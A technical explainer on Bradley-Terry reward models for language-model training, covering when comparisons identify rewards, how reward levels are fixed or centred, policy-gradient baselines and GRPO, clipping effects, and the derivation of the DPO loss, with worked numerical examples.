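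This failure differs from a missing link, although *ResponseRank* covers both with a single condition for identifying rewards up to a constant, strong connection. If no comparison links two groups, shifting one group's rewards relative to the other's leaves the likelihood unchanged, and more replies about the same pairs will never help. If the groups are linked but one has won every comparison so far, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between them grows. More replies about the same pairs will then eventually include a win for the other group, provided that the true gap is finite.

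The wait for an upset may be long. When C's true lead over B is 6, C wins all of 100 comparisons 78% of the time. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) uses a simple sufficient condition: the graph is connected, and both answers in every compared pair have won at least once. For $n$ answers with at least $L$ comparisons of each compared pair, the probability of meeting it is at least

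$$1 - n(n-1)\left(\frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa}\right)^{L}$$

where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the greatest strength to the smallest. For four answers whose rewards lie within 1 of each other, 20 comparisons per pair make this at least 97.7%. If the rewards span 6, the same guarantee takes about 2,500 comparisons per pair.

Bong and Rinaldo prove a more general bound that uses the Fisher information. If the second-smallest eigenvalue of the matrix above is at least $2 \log d$, where $d$ is now the number of items, Ford's condition fails with probability at most $2/\sqrt{d}$. This bound is 2% for 10,000 players in an online game but 100% for four answers to a prompt, so it is uninformative for pools as small as those in language-model training.

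Penalising large rewards always keeps the estimates finite, but it can hide the fact that no chain of comparisons connects some of the items. If people compare only A with B and C with D, a penalty on squared rewards makes the two rewards in each pair average zero. A and C then get equal rewards if A beats B as often as C beats D, although nobody has compared A with C.

### One pair per prompt

Preference datasets for language models often contain one pair of answers for each prompt and one judgment of which is better. Suppose a developer has 10,000 such prompts and gives every answer its own free reward. The two answers in each pair form a connected graph, so the gap between their rewards is identifiable. But one answer won the only comparison in each pair, so no gap has a finite estimate. Every other answer to the prompt, including almost everything the policy might write, is an isolated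 point whose reward could be any number.

Reward models can work because one network scores every prompt and answer, instead of each answer having its own independent reward. Changing the network's parameters to fit one comparison therefore changes its scores elsewhere. ResponseRank points out that single yes-or-no labels could in principle push reward gaps towards infinity, and that the smoothness of neural networks helps to keep them finite. If A beats B, and C is similar to B, a smooth reward function will tend to score A above C too.

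### What shared parameters supply

The simplest case is a linear reward, $r_\theta(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a list of features and $\theta$ their weights. Suppose the features are the number of correct facts and the number of examples in an answer.

| Answer | Correct facts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 2 |

If A beats B 73.1% of the time, a fact adds 1 to the reward. If C beats D 73.1% of the time, an example also adds 1. The rewards of A, B, C and D are then 3, 2, 4 and 3, so C's reward is 1 higher than A's, although no comparison links the two.

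Now suppose that D has no correct facts and three examples. Both comparisons then measure only the value of a fact, so they don't determine the weight $w$ of an example. C's reward minus A's is $2w - 1$, so A is better if $w=0$ and C is better if $w=1$.

In general, the data determine the reward gap between two answers if the difference between their features is a weighted sum of the feature differences within compared pairs. Those pairs can come from different prompts. If each answer has its own feature, equal to 1 for that answer and 0 for all others, this rule reduces to checking whether the two answers are connected in the comparison graph.

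Thousands of prompts with one pair each can therefore determine a linear reward. According to Liu and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gives each prompt and answer 4,096 features, so determining every weight takes at least 4,096 comparisons whose feature differences are varied enough. But the inferred gap between A and C depends on the reward being linear in these features. If people like a second example but dislike a third, the extrapolation is wrong, and comparing A with B and C with D would not reveal the error.

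#### A guarantee for linear rewards

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show what maximum likelihood achieves in this setting. With $n$ comparisons and $d$ features, the estimated weights $\hat\theta$ and the true weights $\theta^*$ satisfy, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(\hat\theta - \theta^*)^\top\big(\phi(x_i,y_i) - \phi(x_i,y_i')\big)\Big]^2} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

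where $y_i$ and $y_i'$ are the answers in comparison $i$ and $C$ is a constant. The left side is the typical error in the predicted gaps of the *compared* pairs. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. In the version of the example where $w$ is free, however, an error of any size in $w$ adds nothing to the left side, so the bound does not limit the error in the gap between A and C.

Zhu and colleagues also assume that the true weights add up to zero, to make them identifiable. This constrains the weights, which generally differ from the rewards. When each answer has its own feature, the weights are the rewards, and the constraint fixes their level. Otherwise its effect depends on the features. If the only features are facts and examples, the true weights of 1 and 1 add up to 2, so the assumption rules them out. If the length of the prompt is a third feature, giving it a weight of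 −2 brings the total to zero without changing any gap between answers to the same prompt. One constraint also cannot make the weights identifiable when the dataset leaves several directions free.

Accurate estimates of the reward gaps between compared answers do not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues show that, for any number of comparisons, there are cases where choosing the answer with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 of true reward on average. This can happen because answers with little data can have high estimates by luck. A *pessimistic* estimate, which marks down answers that the dataset covers poorly, avoids the problem under certain assumptions about coverage, and its loss shrinks at the same rate as the bound above. These theorems assume fixed features, but reward-model training usually changes the features too, so the theorems can guide such training but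 don't guarantee its results.

#### What sharing can get wrong

Shared parameters can also carry patterns over to prompts where they are irrelevant. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that if many of the preferred answers in a dataset are detailed or polite, a Bradley-Terry model may give those features more weight on every prompt. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes such surface cues as predictive in the training data, which is why more data from the same source would not remove them. It proposes estimating how each training pair affects the model's errors on a separate benchmark, reweighting the pairs accordingly, and retraining.

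ResponseRank infers from the classical results that, in practice, a learned comparison is meaningful only between answers or features that similar training comparisons connect. If annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the model will still score a poem and a program on the same scale, but the data provide no basis for comparing those scores.

A restricted reward function can even contradict a unanimous preference. Suppose A has 100 words, B has 110 and C has 300, and everyone ranks them C, A, B. If the reward is linear in length alone, the best fit gives about 2.2 points per 100 words, because C's two wins over much shorter answers outweigh A's win over B. The fitted model then predicts that B beats A 55% of the time, though everyone prefers A. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys theorems showing that such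 reversals can occur for a wide family of training losses, and for richer reward functions than linear ones.

### When people do not follow Bradley-Terry

So far, we have assumed that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. If they do not, the best-fitting reward depends on how often the developer sampled each pair relative to the others, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair and a reward that can be set independently for each answer.

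Suppose a population has three groups of people with perfectly consistent rankings: 50% rank the answers A, B, C; 10% rank them A, C, B; and 40% rank them B, C, A. Overall, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. No Bradley-Terry reward fits all three numbers, because the win rates of A over B and B over C would imply that A beats C 93% of the time.

Suppose the developer draws both answers in each comparison independently from a distribution $\pi$. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, set the derivative of the training objective to zero and find that the best-fitting reward satisfies

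$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \sum_z \pi(z)\,P(y \succ z)$$

for every answer $y$ that $\pi$ can produce. The fit reproduces each answer's *average* win rate against answers drawn from $\pi$, while its errors on individual pairs cancel out. Voting theorists call this average the Borda score, and Halpern and colleagues show that the fitted reward puts the answers in order of it.

Sampling C more often favours B because B does very well against C. The table shows the best fit for two sampling distributions, with C's reward set to zero and A and B equally likely to be sampled in both.

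| Share of C in the sample | Reward of A | Reward of B | Predicted A over B | Actual A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.03 | 1.17 | 46% | 60% |
| 1/10 | 1.23 | 0.98 | 56% | 60% |

The order of A and B changes when C's share passes one quarter. Each fit is the best available for its own sample. The two rewards differ by more than a shift that depends only on the prompt.

Munos and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that if the best Bradley-Terry fit gives the wrong probability for some pair $y$ and $y'$, another distribution over the same answers has a best fit with a different reward gap between $y$ and $y'$. To prove this, they sample $y'$ more often and scale down the probabilities of all the other answers equally. This gives more weight to the error on $y$ against $y'$, so the errors no longer cancel and the old reward is no longer the best fit.

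This problem arises in practice because language models often produce the same answer in several wordings. Suppose a sample contains two wordings of A, two of B and one of C. C's share is one fifth, so A has the highest reward. Adding a second wording of C raises its share to one third and gives B the highest reward, although nobody's opinion has changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. How well it works depends on how well the chosen measure captures similarity between answers.

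Munos and colleagues instead train a model that takes both answers as input and predicts which one people prefer. With enough data, this model can learn the 60%, 60% and 90% figures under any sampling distribution that includes every pair. Unlike a reward function, it does not assign each answer a single number.

Even correct win rates are not enough to determine how strongly people feel. Suppose 30% of people value A over B by 6, and 70% value B over A by 1, with each person following Bradley-Terry. A wins 48.8% of the comparisons, so a single fitted reward puts B slightly ahead, even though people value A over B by 1.1 on average. A population in which everyone is almost indifferent would produce the same win rate. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per annotator is not enough to distinguish such cases, but that two are enough under certain structural conditions. In this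 example, asking each person the same question twice would be enough. If errors are independent, the two replies would agree about 72% of the time in the divided population and 50% in the indifferent one.

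## Fixing the level and training a policy by reinforcement learning

A trained reward model gives every answer a definite number, even though comparisons do not determine the level. Unless a developer chooses the level, the model's starting weights and the side effects of training set it. In standard policy training, the level does not change which policy is best, but it can greatly change how many samples training needs to find that policy.

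### Where the level comes from

The small component that produces the reward, the *reward head*, computes it from a long list of numbers $h(x,y)$, the language model's last *hidden state* for the prompt and answer:

$$r(x,y) = w^\top h(x,y) + b$$

The weights $w$ and the bias $b$ are the same for every prompt and answer, so the bias cancels from the difference between two rewards. The loss therefore has zero slope with respect to $b$, and training on comparisons never moves $b$ from its starting value. Some reward heads have no bias, including the one that *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes as typical.

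The same paper also derives the gradient for $w$, which depends only on the difference between the two hidden states, and the gradients for the hidden states, which are equal and opposite. The loss therefore pushes the preferred answer's reward up exactly as hard as it pushes the other answer's reward down. If every answer had its own independent reward, training would leave the average of the two rewards unchanged.

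When answers' rewards share parameters, a gradient step on one comparison can change their average. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the number of correct facts and the number of examples in an answer, and both weights start at zero. Answer A has two facts and one example, answer B has one of each, and someone prefers A. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight of a fact to 0.05 and leaves the weight of an example at zero. A's reward is now 0.1 and B's is 0.05, so their average has risen from 0 to 0.075. The step also raises the rewards of two answers to another prompt, with ten and nine facts, to 0.5 and 0.45, although nobody has compared those answers.

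For any linear reward with features $\phi$, a step with learning rate $\alpha$ changes the sum of the two rewards by

$$\alpha\,\sigma(-d)\,\big(\|\phi(x,y^+)\|^2 - \|\phi(x,y^-)\|^2\big)$$

where $d$ is the reward gap before the step. The level rises when the preferred answer has the longer feature vector and falls when it has the shorter one, which has nothing to do with how good the pair is as a whole. In a neural network the features change too, so the level also depends on the random seed and the order of the training data.

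### Choosing a zero point

A developer can fix the level by subtracting one constant from all rewards. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes setting a bias so that answers written by the human labelers have an average score of 0. This step comes after reward model training and before reinforcement learning.

Subtracting one constant from every reward cannot correct levels that differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose one prompt has responses with rewards of 12, 11 and 10, and a human demonstration that scores 11. Another has responses with rewards of −2.5 and −3.5, and a demonstration that scores −3. The average demonstration score is 4. Subtracting 4 from every reward brings that average to zero, but the two demonstrations then score 7 and −7.

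Developers can instead shift the rewards for each prompt by a separate constant. Rafailov and colleagues report that earlier work normalised rewards to average zero on every prompt, to lower their variance. The constant depends on how the answers are weighted in the average. Suppose that the *reference policy*, the model before reinforcement learning, writes answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and that their rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The plain average of the rewards is 1, but the average weighted by these probabilities is 0.7. An estimate of the weighted average from four sampled answers would have a standard error of 0.39.

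Another way to set the level is to choose one answer to each prompt and give it a reward of zero. *PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) does this to steer a frozen language model as it generates text. The reference answer is the one the model produces when it always takes the most probable next token. Any other answer's score is its log-odds of being preferred to the reference answer, so a score of 1 means a 73.1% chance of being preferred. The reference answer's own reward remains unknown, but it appears in the formulas only as an offset that doesn't affect the optimal policy.

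| Convention | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average is zero | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average under the reference policy is zero | 1.3 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| C scores zero | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B scores zero | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The gaps between scores are the same in every row, but a score of zero means something different in each, so a developer who publishes scores should state which convention they used.

### Penalising the sum of a pair

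Training can also set the level itself. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, needed comparable levels because they combined the scores of several reward models. They add a penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each compared pair towards zero. Written as a loss to minimise, with $\mathcal{L}$ as the usual Bradley-Terry loss, their method is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\Big[\big(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big)^2\Big]$$

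where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign in an objective that it maximises, which would push the sums away from zero. This is presumably a slip. The same paper notes that reward models trained on labels for single answers, such as judgments of toxicity or factual accuracy, have no free level and need no such correction.

TRL, a library for training language models, includes this penalty as an option called `center_rewards_coefficient`. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, the library's documentation page, lists the option as off by default and recommends a value of 0.01. The page also mentions the older method of subtracting the model's average score.

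If each prompt has one pair of answers and the model can set each prompt's level freely, the penalty fixes the level without changing the gap between the rewards. Rewards of 12 and 11 become 0.5 and −0.5. But if people compare three or more answers to a prompt with one another, the pair sums are all zero only when every reward is zero. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 are already centred, yet their pair sums are 1, 0 and −1, and the average penalty is $2\eta/3$. The penalty therefore shrinks the gaps as well as fixing the level.

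In general, suppose a prompt has $n$ answers, people compare every pair equally often, and the rewards have average $m$ and variance $s^2$. The average squared pair sum is then

$$4m^2 + \frac{2(n-2)}{n-1}\,s^2$$

The term in $m$ sets the level of the rewards, and the term in $s^2$ reduces their spread. The second term is zero with two answers and approaches $2s^2$ as the number of answers grows.

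The shrinkage is small at the recommended setting. If the true rewards are 1, 0 and −1, then with unlimited data and $\eta = 0.01$ the fitted rewards are 0.954, 0 and −0.954, and the predicted chance that A beats B falls from 73.1% to 72.2%. With $\eta = 0.1$, the gap between adjacent fitted rewards is 0.70, and the prediction falls to 66.9%.

Even with one pair per prompt, the penalty can shrink the gaps a lot if the model has no parameter for the level. Suppose the reward is $w$ times the number of facts, the answers have two facts and one fact, and the true $w$ is 1. The pair sum is $3w$, so the model can reduce the penalty only by shrinking $w$. With $\eta = 0.01$ and unlimited data, the best fit is $w = 0.545$. If the model also has a bias, it can fit a bias of −1.5, which makes the sum zero and leaves $w$ at 1. A neural network can usually represent much of the level from the prompt,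 so its gaps should shrink much less than in this extreme example. A developer who needs the gaps intact can subtract each prompt's average reward after training instead of using the penalty.

### Penalising the average of a batch

Hong and colleagues penalise the average reward of a whole training batch. For a batch $\mathcal{B}$ of pairs, their *batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation* adds

$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{2|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal{B}|}\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) + r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)\right)^2$$

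to the Bradley-Terry loss. Positive and negative rewards can cancel across the batch. If a batch contains the three pairs from rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the penalty is zero.

The batch penalty is meant to make reward models more reliable on unfamiliar answers. Hong and colleagues argue that Bradley-Terry training makes the lengths of the hidden-state vectors too variable, and that this is a major cause of overfitting. They trained six base models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 51,200 comparisons labelled by another reward model, ArmoRM, which they treated as the true preference. They tested the trained models on new answers in four settings, with familiar or new prompts and with answers from language models that had or had not supplied training data. With plain Bradley-Terry, rank agreement with ArmoRM (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order) was 0.705 on new prompts and fell to 0.587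 when the answers also came from new language models. The batch penalty gave the best agreement in all four settings.

Another loss fixes the level by adding separate terms that push the reward of every preferred answer above zero and that of every rejected answer below zero. It was consistently less accurate than plain Bradley-Terry. The added terms score every preferred answer as good, though it may only be the less bad of two poor answers.

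Hong and colleagues ran a larger test with an 8-billion-parameter model, a public dataset of about 80,000 comparisons, and RM-Bench, a benchmark whose hard questions depend on subtle differences between answers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
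| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The strongest penalty raised accuracy by 7.9 points on hard questions and lowered it by 6.5 on easy ones, which left overall accuracy unchanged. The model without a penalty was a public model that other researchers had trained, so the top row may also reflect differences in training, but the lower three rows show the same trade-off.

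Centring cannot explain these changes, because a prompt-only shift does not change accuracy. The penalty must have altered the gaps. Hong and colleagues explain this with a formula in which the penalty's gradient for each answer is proportional to that answer's own reward, so extreme rewards are pulled hardest. That formula doesn't follow from their definition. Differentiating the penalty with respect to any one answer's reward gives $\lambda$ times the batch average divided by $|\mathcal{B}|$, which is the same for every answer in the batch. If one answer scores 100 and another −100, and the batch average is zero, the gradient is zero for both.

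If batches are random, the expected squared batch average is $m^2 + v/|\mathcal{B}|$, where $m$ is the mean of the pair averages and $v$ is their variance. The penalty therefore also slightly discourages different levels on different prompts. It is unclear whether this weaker effect is enough to explain the benchmark results.

### The best policy does not depend on the level

Standard policy training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

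$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The average of the log ratio is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* (KL) from $\pi$ to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The number $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate and helps preserve variety.

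We can find the best policy exactly. For a single prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The division by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking the logarithm and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

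Substituting this into the objective for the prompt cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The policy appears only in the KL term, which is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy.

In the example with rewards 2, 1 and 0, reference probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and $\beta = 1$, the numerators are 0.2 × 7.389 = 1.478, 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815, and 0.5. They add up to 2.793, so the best policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.529, 0.292 and 0.179.

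Lemma 2 of Rafailov and colleagues states that two reward functions from the same equivalence class have the same optimal policy. To prove it, let $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$. Then

$$\pi^*_{r'}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, e^{f(x)/\beta}}{e^{f(x)/\beta} \sum_{z} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid x)\, e^{r(x,z)/\beta}} = \pi^*_r(y \mid x)$$

The factor $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ cancels, as in the proof of Lemma 1. With rewards of 12, 11 and 10, the numerators in the example become 32,551, 17,962 and 11,013, and dividing each by their total gives the same probabilities as before: 0.529, 0.292 and 0.179.

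A second argument also covers neural networks that cannot represent $\pi^*$ exactly and training without a KL penalty. Adding $f(x)$ to the reward adds the average of $f(x)$ over prompts to $J(\pi)$ for every policy, so it cannot change which of two policies scores higher. This argument requires that the policy's answers do not influence which prompts come next.

The converse of Lemma 2 also holds when the reference policy gives every answer some probability. The rearranged formula above, which DPO builds on, shows that $\pi^*$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\beta$ determine the reward up to $\beta \log Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt. So the optimal policy preserves exactly the same information about the reward as unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons do.

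Changing the *scale* does change the policy. Doubling the rewards to 4, 2 and 0 has the same effect as halving $\beta$ and raises A's probability from 0.529 to 0.801.

### How a high level slows training

A language model has far too many possible answers for a developer to compute $\pi^*$ directly. Reinforcement learning instead samples answers, scores them and makes high-scoring ones more probable. The simplest estimate of the direction in which to change the policy's parameters $\theta$ multiplies each sampled answer's reward by the gradient of its log-probability:

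$$\hat g = r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad y \sim \pi_\theta$$

This is a *policy gradient*. Suppose the policy gives each of the three answers a number called a logit and picks an answer with probability proportional to the exponential of its logit (a *softmax*). At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so the KL penalty contributes nothing. The gradient of the sampled answer's log-probability with respect to A's logit is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if the sampled answer is A, and −0.2 if it is B or C.

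| Sampled answer | Probability | Estimate with rewards 2, 1, 0 | Estimate with rewards 12, 11, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.6 | 9.6 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.2 | −2.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | −2 |
| Mean | | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Variance | | 0.456 | 21.8 |

The mean is 0.26 in both cases, as the argument about $J(\pi)$ implies, but the variance is 48 times as large at the higher level. To estimate the mean with a standard error of 0.05, a developer would need about 180 samples at the lower level and about 8,700 at the higher one.

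With rewards around 10, each update makes whichever answer the policy writes more probable. If the policy writes C, the worst of the three, the gradient estimate for C's logit is 10 × 0.5 = 5, whereas with the original rewards it is 0. On average, larger pushes towards A outweigh the pushes towards C, but a small batch may contain no A.

If $c$ is the amount added to all three rewards, the variance for A's logit is

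$$0.0075 + 0.16\,(c + 1.675)^2$$

It grows with the square of the level in both directions. Subtracting 10 from the original rewards gives 11.1, which is also far worse than leaving them unchanged.

### Baselines

The standard remedy is to subtract a *baseline* $b(x)$ from the reward before multiplying:

$$\hat g = \big(r(x,y) - b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The baseline must not depend on the sampled answer. It then leaves the mean unchanged, because the average gradient of the log-probability is zero:

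$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

A baseline is a prompt-only shift that the developer chooses for its effect on variance. The examples below show the results of several choices for A's logit.

| Amount subtracted | Variance with rewards 2, 1, 0 | Variance with rewards 12, 11, 10 |
|---|---|---|
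| Nothing | 0.456 | 21.8 |
| Policy's average reward on the prompt | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| $\beta \log Z(x)$ | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Average reward of three other samples | 0.192 | 0.192 |

The original level of the rewards no longer matters when the baseline moves with them, but it still matters when the baseline is a constant shared by all prompts. Subtracting 4 from rewards of 12, 11 and 10, as in the earlier example with human demonstrations, would still leave a variance of 9.4.

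Rafailov and colleagues note that the normalising term $\beta \log Z(x)$ has no effect on the optimal policy, but that without it the policy gradient could have high variance and make learning unstable. Computing the term exactly would require summing over every possible answer. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm that most early RLHF work used, trains a second network to predict how much reward the policy will earn, but this network can also be difficult to optimise. Other work subtracts the reward of a human-written answer, which Rafailov and colleagues describe as essentially a single-sample estimate of the normalising term.

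If levels vary arbitrarily between prompts, a predictor of rewards must also learn those levels, and its errors add variance until it does. Centring each prompt's rewards in advance makes the predictor's task easier but does not change the optimal policy.

### GRPO and other group averages

*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) needs no second network. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ answers, subtracts the group's average reward, and in its original form also divides by the group's standard deviation:

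$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The *advantage* $A_i$ replaces the reward in the policy gradient. Suppose the policy generates A, B, C and C, with rewards 2, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.83, so the advantages are 1.51, 0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. Rewards of 12, 11, 10 and 10 give exactly the same advantages, because a prompt-only shift changes the average by the same amount as each reward.

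Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale too. Rewards of 0.02, 0.01, 0 and 0 also give 1.51, 0.30, −0.90 and −0.90, so a prompt on which the answers are almost equally good can influence training as much as one on which they differ greatly. Dividing discards the sizes of the gaps between rewards, which comparisons can determine under Bradley-Terry and which subtracting the average alone would keep.

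The group average includes the answer whose advantage it helps to compute, so it isn't quite a valid baseline. Without the division, this multiplies the mean gradient by $1 - 1/G$. In the example, a group of four gives 0.195 instead of 0.26. The direction stays the same, and a larger learning rate would compensate. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) avoids this by subtracting the average reward of the *other* answers in the group, as in the last row of the table above.

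Hong and colleagues tested how their batch penalty affects policy training with RLOO. They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a plain Bradley-Terry reward model and another with a penalised one, then scored the policies' answers with ArmoRM. The scores stopped improving in the second half of training with the plain model but kept rising with the penalised one. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, they report that the penalty made answers 40% shorter and raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated benchmark, by 7%. RLOO removes any prompt-only shift, so if nothing clips or rescales the rewards first, these gains must also come from changes to the reward gaps between answers.

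### Clipping and other steps that depend on the level

Some training code clips rewards to a fixed range so that a few extreme scores cannot dominate an update. With a range of −5 to 5, clipping lowers a reward of 12 to 5 but leaves a reward of 2 unchanged, so a prompt-only shift before clipping can change the gaps between rewards after it. The table shows the best policy after shifting rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and then clipping them to this range, again with $\beta = 1$.

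| Shift | Rewards after clipping | Best probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.529, 0.292, 0.179 |
| 3.5 | 5, 4.5, 3.5 | 0.405, 0.369, 0.226 |
| 10 | 5, 5, 5 | 0.200, 0.300, 0.500 |

In the last row, clipping has removed every difference between the answers' rewards, so the best policy is the reference policy. Subtracting a baseline after clipping cannot restore those differences. Subtracting the prompt's average before clipping solves the problem, because the clipped values then don't depend on the level.

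The level also matters if we divide all rewards by one standard deviation computed across prompts. Suppose two prompts each have answers with rewards 2, 1 and 0 and the reference probabilities above. The standard deviation of the six rewards is 0.82, and after division the best policy gives A probability 0.604 on both prompts. If the second prompt's rewards are 12, 11 and 10 instead, the standard deviation is 5.07. The gaps after division are then about six times smaller on both prompts, which has the same effect as a sixfold increase in $\beta$, and the probability of A falls to 0.255.

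Fixed scores that bypass the reward model need the same care. Suppose a developer gives every unfinished answer a score of −1 as a punishment. If the finished answers to a prompt score 2, 1 and 0, this works as intended. If the reward model happens to score them −8, −9 and −10, the unfinished answer has the highest reward, and training will teach the policy to leave answers unfinished.

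## Training a policy directly from comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits a policy directly to comparisons, without a separate reward model or a baseline. Standard reinforcement learning needs the reward model, and usually a baseline to handle the level of that model's scores. Comparisons don't determine that level, so DPO sets it to make the reward a simple function of the policy.

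### Writing the reward in terms of the policy

Recall that the reward can be written in terms of the best policy $\pi^*$:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term is easy to compute for any answer, because a language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the answer's tokens (the pieces of words that make up its text). $Z(x)$ is impractical to compute because it sums over all possible answers, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{450}$ answers exactly 100 tokens long.

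But $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we substitute the formula into the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

In the earlier example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.529, 0.292 and 0.179. The log ratio is log(0.529/0.2) = 0.973 for A and log(0.292/0.3) = −0.027 for B. These differ by 1, so A beats B with probability 0.731, as before.

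In the Plackett-Luce model, each strength $e^{r(x,y)}$ becomes $(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})^\beta\, Z(x)^\beta$. The factor $Z(x)^\beta$ is the same for every answer and cancels at each stage of the ranking:

$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\big(\pi^*(y_k \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_k \mid x)\big)^\beta}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \big(\pi^*(y_j \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j \mid x)\big)^\beta}$$

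### The DPO loss

We don't know $\pi^*$, but we can put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place and adjust it until the observed choices are as probable as possible. Define the *implicit reward* of an answer as

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The DPO loss is then the usual Bradley-Terry loss with the implicit reward in place of a reward model's score:

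$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^+) - \hat r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

For rankings, developers use the negative logarithm of the Plackett-Luce product instead. The loss for a pair is computed from four log-probabilities, one for each answer under the policy and one for each under the reference policy. Training doesn't require sampling new answers.

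Rafailov and colleagues derive the gradient to show what each comparison does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^-) - \hat r_\theta(x,y^+)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

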